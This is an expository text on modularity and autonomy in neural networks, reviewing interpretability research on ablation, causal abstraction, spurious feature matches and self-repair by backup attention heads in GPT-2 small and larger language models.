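A heated room works the same way. In this example, the room temperature is t = 5 + h + f, where 5 is the temperature outside, h is the heater's contribution and f is the fire's. A thermostat sets h = 2(20 − t). With a fire that contributes 6 degrees, the room settles at 17 degrees and the heater contributes 6. Without the fire, the room settles at 15 degrees, only 2 degrees cooler, because the heater now contributes 10. Someone who measured only the heater's output might conclude that putting out the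 fire had changed the heater. If they also measured the room temperature, they would see that the thermostat still followed the same equation.

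## Is a neural network modular by construction?

In the heated room, putting out the fire changed the heater's output but did not change the thermostat's equation. Similarly, ablating one component of a neural network may change the outputs of the other components, but they still compute those outputs by the same rules.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small network in which an input X passes through two layers of activations to an output Y:

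H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂).

These equations have the same form as the structural equations in the last section, but without the term for outside influences, because nothing random enters once the input is given. Ablation and patching each replace one of the network's equations with a fixed value.

Suppose f₁ doubles its input, f₂ adds 1 and f₃ multiplies by 3. An input of 1 gives activations H₁ = 2 and H₂ = 3 and an output of 9. If we set H₁ to 5 instead, H₂ becomes 6 and the output becomes 18, but f₂ still adds 1 and f₃ still multiplies by 3. The program stores weights and activations separately, so overwriting an activation can't alter a component function. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) build this invariance into their definition of an intervention, as Pearl did.

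The network therefore meets all three requirements: level invariance, outside invariance and modularity. Cartwright doubted that the alternative systems modularity requires are always possible. For a neural network, anyone can build one by copying the network's files and changing one function in the copy. Shared weights complicate this slightly. A transformer applies the same attention head at every position in a text, so editing the head's weights changes its behaviour at all of them. But a programmer can give one position its own copy of the weights, or overwrite the head's output only there.

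This kind of modularity is guaranteed, and we can't learn from it how the network solves a task. With random weights, the network would be useless but exactly as modular. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, see a paradox in the fact that researchers know every weight and can set any activation precisely, yet still don't understand the system.

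A trained network doesn't automatically satisfy the stronger principle of independent causal mechanisms. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) treats modularity as part of the meaning of a structural causal model, and independent causal mechanisms as a further conjecture about nature. As *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) states it, a change in one mechanism neither influences the others nor gives information about them. In a network, editing one component function doesn't influence the others. But training adjusts all the weights together, so a late head's function comes to suit the usual outputs of the early heads, and somebody who knew the early heads could probably guess something about the late one. After an ablation, the late head may apply its old function to inputs unlike those it received in training.

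### Functions, roles and variables

The claim that a certain attention head copies a person's name describes the head's component role, a summary of what the head contributes to a behaviour on some class of inputs. The head's component function is a map from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, and is defined without reference to names. The summary may be accurate as long as earlier components mark the right name for the head to find, and inaccurate if someone removes those components, even though the head's function stays the same.

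A researcher may also claim that the network represents a variable, such as which of two people will receive a gift, and that one can change this variable without changing anything else the network represents. This claim can be false even though one can set each activation separately. If the activations that represent the recipient also represent the sentence's tense, changing the recipient might change the tense.

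Other claims are about the weights. An engineer who edits a network to correct a landmark's location will want its other geographical knowledge to stay intact. An ablation can't show that it will, because it leaves the weights unchanged. If one weight serves two relations, as the shape of the chamber did in the carburettor, we can set the output of either relation without changing the other's, but changing the weight alters both relations.

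Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to match functionally meaningful roles. They recommend philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and its content, the thing in the world it represents. Researchers use "feature" for both, so they can easily mistake the ability to set a direction for the ability to set a property by itself. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues also question whether a network has one true decomposition into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, which makes its merit relative, much as autonomy was for Haavelmo.

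### A part that matters only when another is missing

A component's measured effect can change while its function stays the same. Let two components a and b add their outputs, and let b depend on a:

y = a + b, with b = max(0, 1 − a).

In the normal run a is 1, so b is 0 and y is 1. These are the possible ablations:

| Change | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
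| Set a to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set a to 0 and remove b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing b has no effect on y while a is present, but changes y by 1 once a is set to 0. Somebody who removed one component at a time would find no effect from either and might conclude that y depends on neither. Setting a to 0 does not change b's function, max(0, 1 − a), but it makes the claim "b contributes nothing" false, because that description of b's role was correct only while a was 1. A better summary is that b adds whatever a lacks to reach 1, which holds for every value of a.

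Substituting b into the first equation gives y = max(a, 1). This is exact for every value of a, but it is a confluent relation, like the price relation in the apple market, and removing b breaks it. To measure what a itself adds, a researcher can set a to 0 while holding b at its normal value of 0, which lowers the output by 1. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair and have found it in language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classes it as overdetermination, in which several causal pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour.

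### Dependence on context

Suppose instead that the output is a product, y = a × b, and that neither a nor b depends on the other. When a is 2, raising b by 1 raises y by 2. When a is 5, the same change in b raises y by 5. The effect of b depends on its context, but the equation holds in both contexts and correctly predicts both effects. It is therefore fully autonomous with respect to changes in a and b. It would fail the test if, for example, setting a to 5 changed the equation to y = a × b + 1.

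The product lacks additivity. Effects are additive if the effect of making two changes together equals the sum of their separate effects. With a = 2 and b = 3, y is 6. Setting either a or b to 0 lowers y by 6, so additivity would require that setting both to 0 lower it by 12, but it lowers it by only 6. The ablations in the table above aren't additive either. Each alone had no effect, but together they lowered y by 1. In that example, y was a plain sum, and additivity failed because b changed when a did.

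Additivity is a stronger requirement than autonomy. An autonomous relation has to stay true when its surroundings change, whereas additivity also requires a part's effect to be the same size in all surroundings. The claim "b adds 3 to y, whatever a does" requires additivity, but "y is the product of a and b" doesn't. Products are common in transformers because attention heads take weighted mixtures of content from different tokens. If a token's weight halves, the effect of its content also halves, even though the head still works the same way.

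### What a test has to fix

Whether the claim "removing b makes no difference" passes a test depends on choices that a researcher can easily leave unstated. In the earlier example, y = a + b with b = max(0, 1 − a). If a ranges from 1 to 3, removing b never changes y. If a ranges evenly from 0 to 3, removing b changes y by 1/6 on average and by 1 at most. The claim then passes if the test allows an average change of 0.2, but fails if it allows an average of only 0.1 or applies the 0.2 limit to the largest change. The result also depends on the outcome measure. If we record only whether y is above zero, removing b makes a difference only at a = 0.

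Researchers should therefore state the relation they claim, the class and range of interventions, the outcome measure and the tolerance. They should also state whether the network normally produces the altered activations. Suppose that a never falls below 1 on ordinary text. Then b still has a backup role, because it would compensate if a fell to 0, but the network never uses that role on ordinary text. A researcher studying how the network handles such text can reasonably ignore the role, but one who plans to remove a needs to account for it.

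Asiaee gives such claims a statistical form. The researcher declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, and the claim is about the average score over both distributions. In one common design, each part of a proposed explanation is swapped with some probability p. Asiaee points out that raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the claim, because it tests the explanation under much more severe disturbance. Suppose each component of the toy network is removed independently with probability p, starting from a = 1. The output changes only if both components are removed, which happens 1% of the time when p = 0.1 and 25% of the time when p = 0.5. The claim "the output survives ablation" would therefore score 0.99 in the first test and 0.75 in the second.

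For patching, Asiaee describes a score of the following kind:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

In the Eiffel Tower example, the measure might be the model's preference for Paris over Rome. If this is 4 on the sentence about the tower, −2 on the one about the Colosseum, and 1 after patching, the patch has recovered 3/6, or half, of the difference. Recovery scores above 1 count as 1, so a patch that overshoots to 7 gets the same score as one that restores the preference to exactly 4.

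A tolerance also determines how much testing is needed. Under Asiaee's simplest bound, a researcher needs 738 randomly drawn tests to estimate an average score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The number must be fixed in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good would invalidate the guarantee. Asiaee also gives wider intervals that remain valid when researchers check results as they go. These methods don't establish which distribution of interventions is the right one.

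### Matching a network to an algorithm

Many interesting variables appear nowhere in the network's program. For example, a language model might compute 27 + 64 = 91 by adding the ones digits, recording whether to carry a one, and adding the carry to the tens. "Carry" is a variable in this algorithm, but no single line of the network's code computes it. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an algorithm correctly describes a network. The researcher supplies a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, and the description is exact if interventions on the algorithm always have the same results as the corresponding interventions on the network.

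The usual experiment is an interchange intervention. Adding 18 + 11 produces a carry of 0. If we insert that carry into the algorithm's run on 27 + 64, the answer falls from 91 to 81. We then run the network on 27 + 64, replace the activations that supposedly hold the carry with those from 18 + 11, and check whether the network also answers 81. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that an accuracy of 100% means an exact abstraction, and that in practice researchers working on large models settle for an approximate one.

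Calling the network modular now means that one can change the carry without disturbing the digits. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction, a stricter version of the theory, requires each high-level variable to have its own non-overlapping block of network variables.

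Single neurons often make poor blocks, because several neurons may jointly represent one property. Suppose the carry corresponds to the sum of two neurons, u = h₁ + h₂. We can describe the pair by u and the difference v = h₁ − h₂, and swap only u. If h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2 in one run, then u = 3 and v = −1. If u = 7 in the other run, we set u to 7, keep v at −1 and convert back, which gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 4. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover such changes of coordinates. The most common method, distributed alignment search, trains the coordinates to make the swaps produce the algorithm's answers.

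That training creates a danger, since a sufficiently flexible change of coordinates can do the algorithm's work itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be any reversible function, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
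- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

When the activations identify the input uniquely, an arbitrary map can work out from them what value the algorithm's variable would have, even if no part of the network ever computed that variable. After a swap, the map can choose activations that lead to the required output.

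Sutter and colleagues trained maps of limited size on some examples and tested them on others. In one task, a network has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With non-linear maps, they matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights. They also matched it to trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that can't do the task. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of vectors, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy on a small random network.

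These results don't discredit every use of causal abstraction. As the largest model learned the names task, linear maps, which can only rotate the coordinates, followed its performance much more closely than non-linear maps did. Sutter and colleagues think it natural to infer that the information is stored linearly, but admit that they can't justify the inference formally. The non-linear map also had low accuracy when the training and test sentences used different names. So a match is stronger evidence if it carries over to new material, and a match on a trained network means little if the same method does as well on a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparison with random networks for interpretability methods generally. Its title refers to an experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social judgement in a dead fish.

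### Spurious matches with linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding to a language model a neuron that registers whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron connects to nothing later in the model, so the model behaves exactly as before. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron with that direction so that gender seems to control the verb.

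Here is a version with numbers. Let g be the idle neuron, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let n be the number direction, −1 for singular subjects, with positive values leading to a plural verb. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Now choose the coordinates

u = n + 2g and v = n − 2g.

For "man", u is −3 and v is 1, while for "woman", u is 1. If we replace u in the "man" sentence with its value for "woman", keep v, and convert back, we get n = (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and g = 0. The model now writes "are" after "man". The swap makes gender appear to set the verb's number, though g has no effect on anything in the model. This happens because the new coordinates turn a difference in g into a change in n. The swap also produces g = 0, a value that doesn't occur in any sentence.

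Real models often already have a direction that separates the inputs by a property the model doesn't use for the task, so nobody has to add the idle neuron. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They found such maps for the gender example in a model with a billion parameters, and also for the carry in two-digit addition, which a benchmark had proposed as a plausible feature. In the addition case, the two dimensions they found with the map were enough to control the answer, but the model hardly needed them to produce it. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

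They acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal, as b did for a. Their stronger evidence is that, in the spurious cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that moved the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the model does use the subject's number, the two could line up. Their definition still requires the directions to be "causally independent", a term they explain only informally.

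In a similar dispute already under way, Makelov and colleagues had argued in 2024 that a patch can mislead when it uses a direction that doesn't affect the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation may partly overlap with such directions, so using one doesn't prove that the result is an illusion. The objection about parasite features partly avoids this reply, because it claims only that the direction separating the inputs plays no part in the relation being tested, and that direction may still have a real function in other tasks.

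### Scores and assumptions

A high score of this kind validates an explanation in the sense that it agrees with what happened under intervention. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that such validation isn't identification, which requires stated assumptions under which the results support one causal claim and rule out its rivals. In the apple market, the known fact that sellers ignore buyers' incomes served as such an assumption.

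Lin and Liu list assumptions that common methods depend on. When researchers patch heads and conclude that those heads form the mechanism for a behaviour, they assume that the heads include every relevant route, that patching doesn't activate another route, and that the outcome measure captures the behaviour. A large effect from a patch doesn't test these assumptions. Finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour doesn't test them either, because several different circuits may reproduce it.

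Lin and Liu also audited published work to see how often researchers state identification assumptions. One coder examined ten papers chosen to span the main methods. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five offered a validation score as causal support without separating it from identification, and three more did so partially. In a further audit of thirty papers, 19 or 26 substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between two coders.

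The second audit is weak evidence. The coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the papers' main texts lacked such a section. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was also low, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu acknowledge that their samples don't measure how common the problem is. But their argument doesn't depend on the counts, because a and b already show that ablating a component can leave the output unchanged even when that component was producing all of it.

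They want papers that make causal claims to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, list its assumptions, test at least one and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. They expect the objection that such sections would become boilerplate, and answer that reviewers should distinguish real tests from checklists. Researchers can test some of the assumptions directly. For example, they can check whether removing one head activates others by recording what the remaining heads add to the residual stream before and after the removal.

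## Do attention heads keep their roles when other heads are removed?

The most thorough evidence on how the remaining heads respond when others are removed comes from one small grammatical task, called indirect object identification. A language model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs this task. Researchers number layers and heads from 0, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, and layer 11 is the last.

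They measured performance with logits, the scores the network gives tokens before turning them into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A margin of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

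### The heads that copy the name

One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads that together do roughly this. Some heads attend from the second "John" back to the first and detect the repetition. The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they make later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. One class, the negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10), works against the answer by lowering the logit of the name it attends to.

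The claim that a name mover copies whatever name it attends to nearly describes its component function. To test it, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it gave all its attention to a particular name. For name movers, that name was among the five tokens the output favoured most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The calculation uses only the head's own weights and the state of the residual stream after the first MLP, so changing the S-inhibition heads cannot affect the result.

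A name mover's role of outputting the right name depends on the S-inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal from these heads with one from a sentence about three unrelated people, the name movers attended more to John and less to Mary. Changing the text can have a similar effect. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John's gift made both names occur twice, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John.

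### The backup heads

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found, all at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that contain three different names. This removes the information about which name to write, but keeps what those sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5%.

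They then searched again for heads that directly affect the output and found others. They called the eight strongest the backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these had closely resembled the name movers, two had attended equally to both names and copied both, one had mostly copied the first "John", and one had seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Someone who studied only the intact model would not have listed this last head among those that produce the right name.

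The discovery led Wang and colleagues to a test of circuits that is in effect a test of invariance. They run the circuit by itself, with every other head ablated, and compare its margin with that of the whole model. Then they remove the same set of the circuit's heads from both and compare again. A circuit is complete if the two margins stay close no matter which of its heads are removed. A circuit that leaves out the backup heads fails when the name movers are removed, because the whole model can still do the task and the circuit can't.

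With all 26 heads in place, the circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's margin. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class of heads, from both also left their margins close. But searching for the sets that would separate them most produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original margin. So the circuit describes the model well when the model is intact and under many removals, but not under all of them.

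Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

### Direct and total effects

A year later, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. They tested the model with prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner plays.

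McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. A component's direct effect is how much its output adds to a logit if no later component responds to it. Its total effect is the change in the logit after ablating the component and letting later components recompute. In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two were poorly correlated outside the late layers. The researchers had expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones, since ablating a layer should remove its own contribution and might also disrupt later layers.

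This happened because later layers changed their outputs. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while most other attention layers barely changed. Late MLPs, which normally push down the logit of the favoured token, pushed it down less. McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, which grew new heads when it lost one, but conceded that the comparison is loose because the compensation is only partial on average.

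They had ablated whole layers and used only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the data used to train a model called Pythia-1B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

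Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The difference of 0.3 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads across several families of models. Ablation usually still lowered the logit, but the amount of self-repair varied widely. For the same head, it could be absent on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another, so that removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

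Some of it involved no head or neuron at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream by dividing it by a number S proportional to the stream's length, as part of a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the network divides by a smaller number S′ and every other contribution counts for more. If nothing else responds,

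change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair. They traced another part to small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written and do so less after an ablation. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism or follow simple rules.

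### Measuring a head before and after the removal

Ablating one head at a time underestimates how much both the name movers and the backups matter, as in the toy example of a component and its backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set of heads.

Write z₀ for the logits of the intact model and z_M for the logits after ablating a set of heads M, and let δ_M = z₀ − z_M. For a head u and a primary set S, the two effects are

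δ_u = z₀ − z_{u} and δ_{u|S} = z_S − z_{S∪{u}}.

The score for u is the size of δ_{u|S} minus the size of δ_u. Size here means the squared changes in the logits, weighted by how much they affect the model's probabilities. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores zero.

Gong and colleagues relate the difference between the effects to interactions. The interaction of u with one primary head s is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave out:

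I_{u,s} = δ_{u,s} − δ_u − δ_s.

For a larger set T, the interaction is

I_T = Σ_{A⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|A|} δ_A,

where |T| is the number of heads in T, and the sum runs over all its subsets. It follows that

δ_{u|S} − δ_u = Σ_{∅≠R⊆S} I_{R∪{u}}.

The growth in u's effect is the sum of all of u's interactions with the removed heads, taken one at a time, in pairs, and so on.

Suppose an output is 1 as long as at least one of three heads p, q and u is working, and 0 otherwise. Removing any one or two heads changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Removing all three changes the output by 1, so the interaction among the three is 1, which an experiment that tested only pairs would miss. If p and q are the primary set, removing them raises u's effect from 0 to 1, as the formula requires.

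The formula is true of any system with removable parts, so we need measurements to tell whether a network has backups. GPT-2 small had an average margin of 2.57 on the sentences that Gong and colleagues used. They set heads' outputs to zero and recorded how much the margin fell.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
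| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three name movers reduces the margin by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well brings the reduction to 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. Removing the backups reduces the margin by 0.30 when the name movers are present and by 1.02 when they are already gone. About half the margin remains after all eleven heads are removed, so the name movers and the documented backups don't account for the whole behaviour.

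Measured by direct effects, about half of the compensation among heads came from outside the documented backup group. In the intact model, the name movers added 2.52 to the margin and the backups added 0.57, while the other 133 heads together subtracted 0.77. After the removal, the backups added 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and the other heads added 0.39, a gain of 1.16. The negative name mover 10.7 probably supplied some of the compensation from outside that group, since it was repeatedly among the eight heads whose direct effects rose most.

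To check that the model depended on the backups' response, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by 0.57 more than it did when the backups were free to respond. Because the backups still made their normal contribution, this extra loss measures the change in their behaviour. Rescaling explains little of that change, since the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects when the LayerNorm divisors were fixed at their normal values.

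The score also finds backups without using a list of them. It ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for a ranking by ordinary ablation. This result could be circular, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of likely backups from the intact model alone, and the score did at least as well on it. The score did much worse when they instead removed three other heads whose removal caused similar damage.

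The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Twelve tests combined four primary sets with different forms of prompt. The score agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Compensation as a fixed slope

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant until the name movers fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later component always responds to the earlier one, at a fixed rate, and that an ablation makes this response visible rather than switching the component on.

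An ordinary ablation can't settle the matter, because it compares only two states. A component that switches on at some threshold and one that responds in proportion can have the same values at both ends. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the disturbance gradually. They use pairs of prompts that call for opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one about the same subject. Let a be an early component's activation on the prompt and a′ its activation on the partner prompt. With midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and contrast Δ = a′ − a, setting the activation to v amounts to a dose of

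λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the component at its normal value. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, so it gives no information about which prompt the model received. A dose of −1 sets it to its value on the prompt with the opposite answer.

Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4 and the contrast is −4, so the dose is λ = (v − 4)/2. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2, which is beyond the false statement's dose of −1 and which neither prompt produces. For another pair, with activations of 1 and −1, the same ablation gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation therefore disturbs different pairs by different amounts, which might explain some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda found.

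Ahmad and colleagues then measure how much a later component contributes to the right answer at each dose. They replace its activation with the one it has on the partner prompt, where the early component gets the mirror-image dose, and record how much of the margin disappears. Their claim is that this contribution follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The constant "own" is the later component's contribution when the early one carries no signal, and the slope γ measures how strongly the two are coupled. If γ is negative, the later component is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the early signal weakens. If γ is positive, it is a relay, which passes the signal on.

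For one neuron in the language model Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line on true statements is E(λ) = −0.33 − 0.73λ, where λ is the dose of the early signal. At the normal dose of 1, the neuron contributes −1.06, which works against the right answer. Its contribution is −0.33 at a dose of 0 and +0.40 at −1. Removing the early signal therefore shrinks the neuron's negative contribution by 0.73, so the answer partly survives even though no component has switched on.

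### How well the line fits

The main experiment covered four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, Ahmad and colleagues found a core of one or two MLP neurons that carried slightly more than half of the model's ability to tell true statements from false ones. From the weights alone, they also chose later components whose output favours or suppresses words such as "true" and "false". They call these components "directions", though most of the examples they discuss are single neurons.

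Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. These 68 respond to the core, whether or not the response is linear. Seven of the remaining 13 had slopes close to zero, and a component that doesn't respond also follows a straight, flat line.

The better evidence for straightness comes from predictions at doses not used to fit the lines. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, fixed it, and then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model. The predictions required separate constants for true and false statements; with a single constant, those for one model, Mistral, were worse than guessing the average.

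These new doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would do fairly well. A quadratic curve did better than the line, with about a sixth of its squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the line is a good first approximation. They also note that allowing for curvature hardly changes the estimated slopes. Stronger doses would be a harder test, but beyond −1 the responses level off and the lines fail. The law therefore covers only doses from −1 to 1, roughly the range the core takes on ordinary prompts. The lines also describe averages over hundreds of pairs and have not been shown to explain differences between individual prompts.

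A second experiment again used GPT-2 small and the names task, with the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the known circuit lie in later layers, where a change to the core can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven counteracted changes to the core. Five of the seven were backups. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Of the other three heads, 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded, and 11.10 responded along a curve. All ten heads followed the law when Ahmad and colleagues used a different reference for their measurements, so the count depends partly on the method.

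### Do the two accounts conflict?

In the normal state, where λ is 1, a component contributes own + γ. If own and γ cancel, it contributes nothing, so it looks dormant even though its slope isn't zero. The toy backup b = max(0, 1 − a) from the previous section behaves this way, rising in a straight line as a falls from 1 to 0. The same head can be dormant and have a standing coefficient, because "dormant" describes its contribution at one dose and "standing coefficient" describes how that contribution changes between doses.

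On this line, lowering the dose from 1 to 0 changes the later component's contribution by −γ. Apart from differences in how the two groups remove heads and measure effects, this is the growth that conditional co-ablation tests for. If the slope γ isn't zero, the two components interact, so the effect of removing both differs from the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Removing name movers and backups together does extra damage, as one would expect from counterweights.

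Gong and colleagues' results on partial removal also suggest a gradual change. When they scaled the name movers' outputs down to zero in four equal steps, the average loss from ablating a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. A single switch would have produced a jump. An average over eight heads could hide several switches that flip at different points, but Ahmad and colleagues' lines for individual heads make this less likely.

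The accounts differ more on the heads' roles. Ahmad and colleagues describe compensation as the release of an opposition that was already there. This fits 10.7, which lowers the right name's logit in the intact model and lowers it less when the name movers are removed. It fits the backups less well because, as a group, they already supported the right name before the removal and supported it more afterwards. Both kinds of head have a negative slope despite this difference, so a common straight-line form doesn't establish Ahmad and colleagues' suggestion that self-repair has a single mechanism. Rescaling, erasing neurons and shifts of attention could all produce roughly straight lines.

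The backups plausibly shift their attention. Ahmad and colleagues compared what the core writes with the weights that determine where each of the ten later heads attends. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.82. They found no such relation for the weights that determine what a head copies. A backup may therefore keep copying whatever it attends to, but attend more to Mary when the name movers have not yet written her name.

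The two groups also reach different results for head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as an example of a dormant backup, whose direct effect rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after the removal. Ahmad and colleagues find a slope of −0.012, which is not reliably different from zero. At least two differences in method might explain this. Gong and colleagues set three heads to zero and measured 10.6's direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues moved two heads towards their values on a partner prompt and measured 10.6's total effect, which includes any reaction in layer 11. Measuring both effects under both interventions could show which difference matters.

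The measured effect of rescaling may also depend on the kind of intervention. Rushing and Nanda attributed possibly 30% of self-repair to rescaling, whereas Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Replacing an output with zero or with unrelated material tends to shorten the residual stream vector, but replacing it with its value on a closely matched prompt doesn't necessarily do so. Both estimates may therefore be right.

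### Is the law itself autonomous?

Removing one head leaves the component functions of the others unchanged, but a statement of a head's role, such as "head 10.7 lowers the margin by this much", fails once an intervention disturbs the name movers. The line E(λ) = own + γλ gives the head's contribution at each dose λ, so it still holds approximately under a class of interventions that make the simpler statement false. It is therefore more autonomous with respect to that class.

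But the line's slope combines every step from the core to the logits, so the line isn't a component function. The core's signal may pass through other components before it reaches the later head, and that head's output may pass through more on its way to the logits. In Haavelmo's terms the slope is confluent, like the price relation in the apple market, so we should expect it to change when one of these steps changes.

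Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the exception, head 11.10, followed a curve because it received the core's signal largely through head 10.7, which they had not controlled. To test this, they added 10.7 to the core and controlled all three heads together. The response of 11.10 became almost perfectly straight, and its slope went from −0.07 to −0.27. Every other head's slope changed by a factor of between 0.73 and 1.08.

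They take this as a success for the law, which holds once the intermediate head is controlled. The result also measures how autonomous the slopes are. Most are fairly stable under this change in 10.7, but the slope of 11.10 is not. The experiments on true and false statements gave a related result. In the models with two core neurons, slightly disturbing both together moved the later components by more than the sum of the effects of disturbing each separately, so a component's response to one core neuron depends on the state of the other.

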